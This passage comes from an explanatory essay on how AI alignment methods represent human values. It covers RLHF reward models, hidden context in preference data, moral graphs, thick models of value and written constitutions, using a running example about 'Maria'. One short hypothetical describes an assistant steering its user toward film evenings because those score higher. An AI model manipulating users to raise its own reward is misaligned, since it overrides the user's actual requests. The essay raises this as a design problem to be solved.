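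Maria may also have no existing relative weights for enjoyment and duty for the method to find. The Stanford entry on preferences quotes Robert Nozick's view that reasons don't come with weights already assigned, and that people assign the weights in the course of deciding. If he is right, Maria sets the weights only when she makes up her mind about this evening, and she could have settled on different ones. Armstrong's averaging over possible futures would still produce a number. But Armstrong notes that if someone is equally likely to end up giving a value a weight of 0 or 1, the AI will set it at 0.5, and that person will disagree with the AI either way.

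## What happens when an AI learns every kind of evaluation from comparisons?

Armstrong's method requires data on how strongly a person holds each of her preferences and which ones she calls moral. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually record only which of two answers a person picks.

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether she can skip the hospital and go to the concert. Answer A is that she deserves an evening off and her friend will understand. Answer B is that her friend may be counting on her, and that she should phone the hospital first. Developers can train the chatbot on such pairs in three steps:

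1. They show the two answers to many people, each of whom picks the better one.
2. They fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the answers people pick tend to score higher than the ones they reject.
3. They let the chatbot write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, because people don't all pick the same answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

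chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the chance of picking A is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more, it is 73 per cent, and if A scores 2 points more, it is 88 per cent. Conversely, if a share p of people pick A, the gap in scores that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to be more likely to give the answers people picked and less likely to give the ones they rejected. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that it still learns from the same kind of data.

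The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores depends only on how reliably people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99 per cent prefer an answer that gives a safe dose of a medicine to one that gives a lethal dose. The gap between the scores is about 4.6 in both cases. The method therefore puts every kind of evaluation on one scale, as the scale claim requires, but that scale doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

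### Why ask only which is better?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave an early argument for this approach. They assume that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules, where "values" means all of a person's detailed preferences rather than general goals such as happiness or loyalty. But people can often judge particular cases even when they can't explain their intuitions. Developers can therefore ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better or worse, and train a system to reproduce the answers.

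People can train an AI on comparisons without first having a theory of value or separating values from facts. For an AI trained to make statements, "rain falls from clouds" can count as one of the better ones. Irving and Askell didn't think asking people direct questions would be enough, because quick answers contain biases and some questions require knowledge that people lack. They then discussed having AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge.

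The uniform format also lets researchers use the same tools on very different material. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses choices between chatbot answers alongside choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups should survive an accident. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026) converts both rankings of chatbot answers and opinions about who should receive a kidney into utilities. This would be very hard if preferences and moral judgements had nothing in common formally.

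Each judgement is also fairly quick to make. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) had five graduate students rank four chatbot answers to a request. The task took them about ten minutes, and a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons. But large datasets can be expensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew on more than 3,600 people in five countries, and the company that supplied the annotators paid them between 28 and 90 dollars an hour.

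The convenience may also have discouraged researchers from asking what they are measuring. Smart and colleagues read 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values. This matters more because people aren't always answering the same question when they make comparisons.

### Two questions in one dataset

Suppose half the people who see the two answers to Maria are asked which one they like better, and 70 per cent pick A, the reassuring one. The other half are asked which answer an assistant should give, and only 30 per cent pick A.

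| Comparisons used | Share picking A | A's score minus B's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which do you like better?" | 70% | 0.85 |
| "Which should an assistant give?" | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Both, three of the first for each of the second | 60% | 0.41 |

A reward model trained on comparisons from either question alone would score one answer clearly higher. If it is trained on equal numbers of comparisons from both, it scores the answers equally, although neither group was indifferent. The developers couldn't detect this from the pooled choices, because they would see the same 50 per cent split if everybody had chosen at random.

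The last row shows that the outcome depends on how often the developers ask each question. This supplies the missing exchange rate between liking and duty, but arbitrarily. If the developers collect three times as many answers to the first question because it is quicker to answer, liking outweighs duty, even though nobody decided that it should.

The AI company Anthropic collected comparisons in which people chose the more helpful and honest answer, and others in which they chose the more harmless one. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trained reward models on each set separately and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the models scored one safe answer and one harmful one.

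| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about which answer was more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so it would be a poor choice on its own. The combined model identified them well, but it rated the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. A harmful answer is often more helpful than a refusal because it does what the user asked, and the combined model had no way to determine whether helpfulness or harmlessness mattered more for a given prompt.

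Siththaranjan and colleagues call the question a *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's choices but that the reward model never sees. The identity of the person choosing is another example. They propose a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. They can then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves and how much comes from hidden context. In one version of the model, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. So researchers can detect that a dataset mixes questions even if nobody recorded which question applied to each comparison.

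Using the spread can also make the model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread, the other version of their model ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4 per cent of the time instead of 32.1, and identified helpful answers just as accurately. This is close to Armstrong's suggestion of taking the lowest score for some preferences. It seems sensible for jailbreaks, but the comparisons don't justify this choice of how to combine two evaluations.

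### The Borda count again

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a general result about reward models trained on mixed comparisons. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of winning against the others.

The example of Maria's two moral theories therefore applies here too. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons ask what people like, and everyone ranks three answers A ≻ B ≻ C. The other 40 per cent ask what an assistant should say, and everyone ranks the same answers B ≻ C ≻ A. B again comes first because its average chance of winning is 70 per cent, while A's is 60 per cent, even though A wins most of the direct comparisons between them. Maria chose to use the Borda rule, but developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to mixed data use it even if they don't realise it.

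This matters because comparisons leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 per cent each gain 50. On average, mentioning it is worth

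0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50 = 9.2.

But 80 per cent of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4 and mentioning the grant would be a mistake, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of the averages.

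The same would be true if the mixed judgements came from one person. Maria might slightly prefer the reassuring answer as a reader but think it seriously wrong as advice. If we ask her both questions once, her slight preference and her serious objection each count as one vote.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids part of the problem by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each of 2,387 people, which keeps one person's answers apart from another's. Each model still combines that person's answers to different questions. Separating those would require recording the question as well as the person.

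### Do people really answer differently?

The figures of 70 and 30 per cent are invented, but Irving and Askell gave a simple reason to expect real people's answers to the two questions to differ too. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. We could learn what a community considers the right amount by asking how much the second player *should* return, but not by asking how much most players *do* return.

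Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested two questions that seem to have the same answer. They invented four codes of conduct, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. People in one group, who didn't know about the code, saw an item and said which of the three features it had. The researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of them. People in another group read the code and said whether the item violated it. Twenty people from each group judged each of the 2,000 items per code.

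People who judged the rule found violations less often than the first group's answers about the features implied. The difference averaged about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the features were for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office, didn't remove it. Programs trained on the first group's answers found violations too often, and lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels.

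Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. If this is right, people asked about a rule consider what their answer would do, as well as whether it is true.

The study asked yes-or-no questions rather than asking for comparisons, and it didn't compare preferences with moral judgements. But it is strong evidence that wording matters, because logic seemed to guarantee that wording wouldn't matter in this case. No logical rule connects the answer someone likes with the answer an assistant should give, so we have even less reason to expect those two answers to match.

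#### What "preference" data contain

Later datasets tell participants more explicitly what to judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* told its participants to rely solely on their own opinion and personal preferences, and notes that people in other "preference" datasets often follow an external set of criteria. So two datasets with the same label may contain answers to different questions. Its instructions still asked people to consider their "preferences, values, and interests" together, so each participant had to decide how much her values counted.

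For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each of several contentious prompts. The participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a program that ranked the same answers by the company's published rules for its chatbots. But OpenAI didn't adopt every change the rankings suggested. It explained that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences about specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. Someone may enjoy a persuasive political answer and still think it dangerous for a chatbot to send tailored versions to millions of voters.

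*Where Should Society Draw the Line* describes the resulting dataset, CoVal, in which participants could rank the four answers twice, first by personal preference and then by what would be best for the world overall. They could also mark any answer as unacceptable. The second ranking resembles Harsanyi's ethical preferences, except that participants didn't have to imagine being anyone else.

One of the prompts is whether people should stop eating beef. The four answers are:

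- A: a list of considerations on both sides
- B: a defence of personal choice
- C: a defence of beef as part of many cultures
- D: an argument that people should stop

Fourteen people ranked the options twice, once by personal preference and once by what was best for the world. Eight gave the same ranking both times, and four changed only which options were tied. The other two each reversed the order of at least one pair, and one of them ranked C first by personal preference and last for the world.

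We can't tell from one prompt how often the two rankings differ. Participants also made the second ranking just after the first, which may have encouraged them to repeat it. Still, the example suggests that the two questions often give similar results when people judge a chatbot's answers. This may be because people judge how a chatbot says something as well as what it says. Several of the fourteen objected to D because it told people what to do. Someone who thinks that eating beef is wrong could share that objection, so their rankings of the answers don't reveal how they would rank the diets.

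#### Reasons that comparisons bring out

People may also think about different things when they compare two answers than when they describe good behaviour in general. *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the 2024 critique with almost the same name) counted the themes in two datasets, one in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another and one in which they described in a survey how an AI should behave.

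| Theme | Explaining a comparison | General survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Fairness came up about sixteen times as often in the survey. The question may not explain all of the difference, because the two datasets also came from different people and covered different material. Ordinary requests for information may not raise fairness issues. But that is itself a problem if developers hope to learn about fairness by comparing answers to such requests.

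A comparison doesn't record these reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) therefore asked OpenAI's participants to write and rate criteria for good answers to each prompt, then used the criteria to score new answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75 per cent of pairs. Individuals disagree, so no single set of scores could predict all their choices. But the criteria do show what a person was judging, which we can't learn from her choice alone.

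### Rankings that a score can't express

Even if developers asked everyone the same question, a reward model could represent only some of the rankings people have. Like any utility function, it can't leave two answers uncompared.

The choice between banking and design shows what it does instead. Suppose people are evenly split between the two careers, and still evenly split when banking comes with a small bonus, but 95 per cent prefer banking with the bonus to banking without it. If they compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for banking with the bonus, 0 for design and −0.66 for banking without it.

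| Comparison | Share of people | Prediction from the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking with bonus over banking | 95% | 79% |
| Banking with bonus over design | 50% | 66% |
| Design over banking | 50% | 66% |

The reward model wrongly predicts that the bonus makes banking more popular than design, and it underestimates how many people want the bonus. The even splits might come from people who can't compare the careers or from people who firmly prefer opposite ones. The scores don't distinguish between these cases.

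If everyone has the same circular preferences about the three boxes of ornaments, the best fit gives all three boxes the same score. This makes people with definite preferences look indifferent, as in the pooled example.

#### No line between acceptable and unacceptable

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. A high score therefore doesn't mean an answer is good, and the best of four terrible answers still ranks first.

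The beef prompt shows that people with the same ranking can disagree about which answers are acceptable. Four of the fourteen participants ranked the answers A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D by personal preference. When asked separately which answers were unacceptable, one of them rejected none, two rejected only D, and one rejected both C and D. A reward model trained on their rankings alone could not distinguish these four people.

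When a dataset has no such question, researchers have to choose the line between approval and disapproval themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* uses the weights people gave to eight features of kidney patients. It assumes that a person approves of giving a simulated patient a kidney exactly when the patient's weighted total is above zero. Each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so everyone approves of about half the patients. This assumption is convenient for simulating elections, but it isn't evidence about whom anyone would refuse a kidney.

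#### Patterns of behaviour

Developers may want to reward an AI for each step it takes in a series of actions. The reward function is called Markovian if each reward depends only on the current situation and action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that Markovian rewards can't express preferences about how things go over time.

For example, suppose Maria wants an assistant to remind her about the hospital visit exactly once, on either Monday or Tuesday. Let m₁ be the reward for reminding her on Monday and m₀ the reward for not doing so, and let t₁ and t₀ be the corresponding rewards for Tuesday.

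1. One reminder has to earn more than two or none, whichever day it comes. So m₁ + t₀ and m₀ + t₁ must each be greater than both m₁ + t₁ and m₀ + t₀.
2. The first two totals added together must then be greater than the last two added together.
3. But both sums are m₁ + m₀ + t₁ + t₀, so neither can be greater.

Maria's ranking is complete and transitive, but no choice of rewards can represent it. The solution is to describe Tuesday's situation as including whether the assistant has already reminded her. Consequentializers do the same when they include a broken promise in the description of an outcome. A reward model for a chatbot usually scores a whole answer at once, so it can easily penalise repetition within it. But the problem returns for anything that depends on several conversations, such as whether the chatbot treats Maria and Joseph alike.

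Fairness causes a related difficulty when chance is involved. Suppose an AI has to allocate one kidney, and Maria's friend and Joseph need it equally. Many people think drawing lots would be better than choosing either of them directly. If each outcome has a reward of 5, the lottery's average reward is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 5 = 5, the same as for choosing Joseph. If the outcomes have different rewards, the lottery's average is lower than the reward for the better one. So an AI that maximises its average reward never has a reason to prefer the lottery, unless the reward also depends on how it made the decision.

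Developers can always enlarge the description until a reward function fits, but they would also need comparisons that teach the reward model how to use the added information. Someone who sees two answers to Maria's question can say which one is better, but not whether the chatbot would be fair to Joseph, because they haven't seen what it told him.

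## How else could an AI represent what people value?

Developers who find that comparisons leave too much out could collect more of them, or they could record something else about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for recording something else, because preferences without reasons are a poor guide to new options, as with Ann and Ben's fourth flat. The paper therefore models a decision in three stages:

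1. Evaluate: the person judges the options by several separate standards, such as how enjoyable or how loyal each one is.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other in the way the situation calls for, and may leave some options uncompared.
3. Decide: she chooses an option that fits the result.

In the first stage, Maria ranks her options for the free evening by enjoyment and, separately, by morality. In the second she reaches an overall verdict, and in the third she goes to the concert or the hospital. By itself, her choice is direct evidence about the third stage and only indirect evidence about the first two.

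An engineer might treat the standards as features, like the rent and quietness of a flat, and learn their weights. The paper objects that many standards aren't features anyone can observe directly in an option. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. A utility function can use that judgement as an input, but some other process has to produce it.

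### What a good assistant would do

The paper proposes aligning each AI system with the standards for its role rather than with anyone's preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards.

Developers already do this to some extent, since the people who rate answers for a company often apply set criteria instead of their own tastes. Their choices are then evidence about a standard, which matters when the standard and people's tastes differ. If a company asked users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot should write them. The paper suggests that copyright holders could have a veto, which averaging everyone's enjoyment wouldn't give them.

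When Maria asks about careers in banking and design, a good assistant accepts that the two may be incomparable, helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It doesn't guess the answer from her taste in concerts. If she is angry and asks for help hurting somebody, it may refuse or try to dissuade her.

This proposal is attractive, but it leaves many conflicts unresolved. If Maria asks whether she can skip the hospital, respect for her autonomy is a reason to say it's up to her, and respect for her values is a reason to remind her how much loyalty matters to her. The system would also have to learn the standards from people's judgements, quite possibly from comparisons. So the proposal changes what developers ask people more than what they store. That could still make a large difference, since the wording of the question affected judgements about the four codes of conduct so much.

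#### A reason to leave gaps

The paper accepts that people readily weigh their values against each other in narrow settings, as when they compare price and quality while buying groceries. A single score can work well there, but less well for an assistant that moves between settings.

Suppose an assistant usually scores 9 for an evening of film recommendations and 4 for an evening of advice on a painful family decision. If it tries to maximise its total score over the year, it has a reason to steer its user towards films. Giving it a separate scoring rule for each kind of request doesn't remove that reason, because it still adds the scores up.

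The paper suggests an assistant that ranks the ways of handling a given sequence of requests but doesn't compare one sequence with another. It would try to give Maria good advice when she wanted advice, without preferring the evenings when she wanted films. A reward model fails to represent gaps in a ranking, but here a designer would put them in on purpose, for safety. The paper admits that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

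### A graph of wiser values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a structure called a moral graph. Its basic unit is a "values card", which lists what someone pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out whatever is only a means to an end. For example, if Maria is looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend, she might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the quiet would go on her card.

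Cards are more specific than words like "honesty". Three people who value honesty would have three different cards if one attends to how strong the evidence is for what she says, another to how the listener might misunderstand her, and the third to whether her words feel true to herself.

A link between two cards records that one value is wiser than the other in a certain context. "Wiser" here means that someone who learns to choose by that value no longer needs the other one, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters. In the trial, for instance, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

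Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or somebody wants to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The process then had three steps:

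1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If she offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about meaningful choices she had made herself. It then drafted a card, which she could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which somebody moves from one value to another. The participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser.
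3. The researchers added a link when a majority agreed that the person had.

This took about 15 minutes per person and produced 85 values and 100 links.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Participants who arrived at a card | 97% |
| Participants who felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Participants who thought their value had ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| Participants who gained respect for the others | 75.2% |
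| Circles among the links | One, small |

Two comparison groups instead submitted short statements and voted on them. They rated their process lower on every question the researchers considered relevant.

#### From the graph to an answer

The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the winning value in a context. Suppose participants judge clarity wiser than reassurance for someone in Maria's situation, and supporting her own decision wiser than clarity. Clarity and support each win one comparison, so counting wins gives a tie.

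PageRank works as if a reader kept following links from less wise values to wiser ones. At each step she has a small chance, conventionally 15 per cent, of jumping to a random value instead. She also jumps when there is no link to follow. A value's score is the share of her time she spends on it. In this example the scores are about 0.18 for reassurance, 0.34 for clarity and 0.47 for support. Support scores highest because it has a link from clarity, which itself has a link from reassurance.

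Developers could then have people or a language model rate how well each possible answer follows the winning value, and train the chatbot on the ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this step but leave it for later work.

They also looked at the cards of women who had considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more participants added links, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph can identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one value in one scenario.

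Another test measured whether values carry over to new situations. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the other two scenarios 38.3 per cent of the time. The software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which may have made them seem suitable wherever they came from, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The result is also in some tension with the claim that the cards are specific to their contexts.

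The biggest weakness is that participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. One check would be to write equally convincing stories in which people move in the opposite direction.

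### Structure or plain text?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, treat the moral graph as one of a family that they call thick models of value. As with the thick content of a word like "loyal", the aim is to record more than approval. A thick model places limits on what can count as a value, much as a programming language can refuse a word where it expects a number. It might do so in several ways:

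- It excludes things that people want only as a means, such as wealth.
- It accepts a norm only if a community actually practises it.
- It counts a change of values as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

The last of these could apply to someone torn between honesty and tact. She might come to see both as parts of respecting the person she is talking to, and use that to decide when to be blunt.

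Edelman and colleagues argue that such distinctions can't be drawn from preferences. If Maria scrolls through her phone all evening, a record of her choices doesn't show whether she values what she reads or can't stop. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. But to decide which conditions to exclude, they need a view of what is good for people, which they can't get from the preferences themselves.

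It is harder to say how rarely researchers use thick descriptions. Smart and colleagues classified 66 per cent of their 94 papers as describing values thinly and 3 per cent as describing them thickly, but two readers of the same paper agreed on this question only 53 per cent of the time. They agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, and 90 per cent of the papers do. The sample also came from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so it was likely to include many papers that represent values as preferences.

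Smart and colleagues would look for alternatives in anthropology, where researchers study what values mean to particular people in particular settings. They don't turn these meanings into a data structure, and they may doubt that anyone should. They are also uneasy about researchers replacing human judges with language models. The same concern applies to the moral graph, since GPT-4 conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote the stories.

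#### Written rules

Many developers describe in ordinary language how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known examples. In the original version of Anthropic's method, a language model reads a principle and picks which of two answers fits it better, and these picks replace human comparisons in training. The developers represent values as text, and the language model decides how that text applies to each case.

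Edelman and colleagues object that bare principles leave too much undecided. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps her pass, refusing helps her learn, and explaining the ideas does a little of both. If the developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, they can't foresee how the new instruction will interact with the old one.

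This complaint is fair for a list of short principles, but weaker for a long document with reasons, worked examples and clear priorities among its rules. Plain text can also guide choices fairly well in practice. In OpenAI's study of contentious prompts, people mostly agreed with the program that applied the company's published rules. The values cards are also short pieces of text, so a person or a language model still has to interpret them.

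Rules can exclude an action altogether, which is hard to do with weights. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's note so that she can miss work and visit her friend. The forged note scores 9 for helpfulness, and a polite message asking her manager to swap shifts scores 6. If forgery carries a penalty of 5, the note drops to 4 and the chatbot chooses the message. But if Maria would otherwise lose her job, the note's helpfulness might rise to 15. It would then score 10 after the penalty, and the chatbot would forge it. With a rule against forgery, the chatbot excludes the note before adding up any scores, however helpful the note would be.

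A rule of this kind can also work as a side constraint, which forbids the chatbot to forge notes without requiring it to stop other people from forging them. If every available action breaks some rule, excluding the actions that break rules leaves the chatbot nothing to choose. Developers can prevent this by making sure that at least one option, such as declining to help, never breaks a rule.

### Handing back the hard choices

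The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose idea of parity came up in the discussion of Maria's two careers, has proposed building it into AI. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) blames the failures of current systems on mistaken assumptions about values, which further training can't repair. One such assumption is that a machine can pursue a value by pursuing a measurable substitute. For example, an American program for finding the sickest patients used expected medical costs to measure need. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so their costs were lower, and the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found.

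Chang would instead have machines process information about values directly. Separate small programs would each handle one group of choices in which the same things matter, and would ask a person to decide when a choice is truly hard. A career advice system might reject the terrible banking job by itself but let Maria choose between the good banking job and design. Her answer would be part of how her values develop, and the system would record it that way rather than as a preference she already had.

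This fits the small-improvement cases better than any single score does. The medical example supports it less than it seems to, because a better measure of sickness would also have helped those patients, and it isn't obvious what information about need would look like without measurements. The system would also have to distinguish options that are on a par, where Maria should make up her mind, from options it doesn't know enough about, where she may just need more facts.

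### A defence of rankings

Someone who thinks that values are rankings can find rankings in each of these proposals. Judging one answer better than another by the standard of a good assistant means comparing them. Two of the three stages in a decision produce rankings, at least where the person can compare the options. A ranking can also replace an exclusion rule by putting every forbidden answer below every permitted one, which leads to the same choice whenever at least one answer is permitted.

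The moral graph is the clearest case. Its links are comparisons of values, which PageRank turns into numbers. PageRank also ranks values that no participant compared, which assumes that wisdom is roughly transitive. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold over a single step but needs more research beyond that. So PageRank completes the partial ranking that participants supply for each context.

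A defender of rankings can add that any system has to produce one answer. If its choices are consistent, some ranking describes them, even if the developers stored the values in another form.

The last point needs a qualification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a rule that protects an agent with gaps in its ranking from losing out through a series of trades. Under this rule, the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has turned down. If it turned down banking with the bonus on Monday, it refuses banking without the bonus on Tuesday, though it might have accepted that job without Monday's offer. No ranking of the jobs alone describes this behaviour, but the defender can make a ranking fit again by including Monday's offer in the description of Tuesday's options, as a consequentializer would.

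The reply therefore succeeds as a claim about form, but it leaves out what a developer would need to know besides the ranking. Suppose two chatbots both rank "phone the hospital first" above "take the evening off". One has stored the reason that Maria should know how her friend is before she decides, and the other has stored the reason that her friend is counting on her. Maria then writes that she has phoned, and that her friend is stable but lonely. The first chatbot's reason no longer applies, so it can leave the decision to her, while the second chatbot's reason is now stronger. A ranking of every possible conversation would distinguish the two chatbots, but nobody can collect one. Edelman and colleagues point out that even choosing which comparisons to ask about requires some idea of what the person might value.

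The context on each link of the moral graph also shows where a comparison applies. A parent can think firmness is wiser than patience with a child who won't do his homework without thinking the same about a child who is ill. The graph can also give grounds for revising a value. If Maria stops ranking ambition above friendship, a record of her preferences before and after shows only that they changed, while a link would record whether people think she had learned something.

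There is some evidence for storing reasons, since the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote predicted people's choices somewhat better than chance. The evidence for recording scope is indirect but stronger. The reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together preferred harmful answers far more often than the one trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. Recording which question each comparison answered might have prevented some of this.

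The larger promises rest mostly on argument. The trial of the moral graph measured what participants thought of the process and the graph, but not how a chatbot trained on it would behave. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, and Chang's draft proposes a design without testing it. The claim that a graph can be used to distinguish a gain in wisdom from a mere change of mind rests on people's reactions to stories about invented characters. A harder test would be to follow real people whose values had changed and ask them, a year or two later, whether they still thought the change was for the better.
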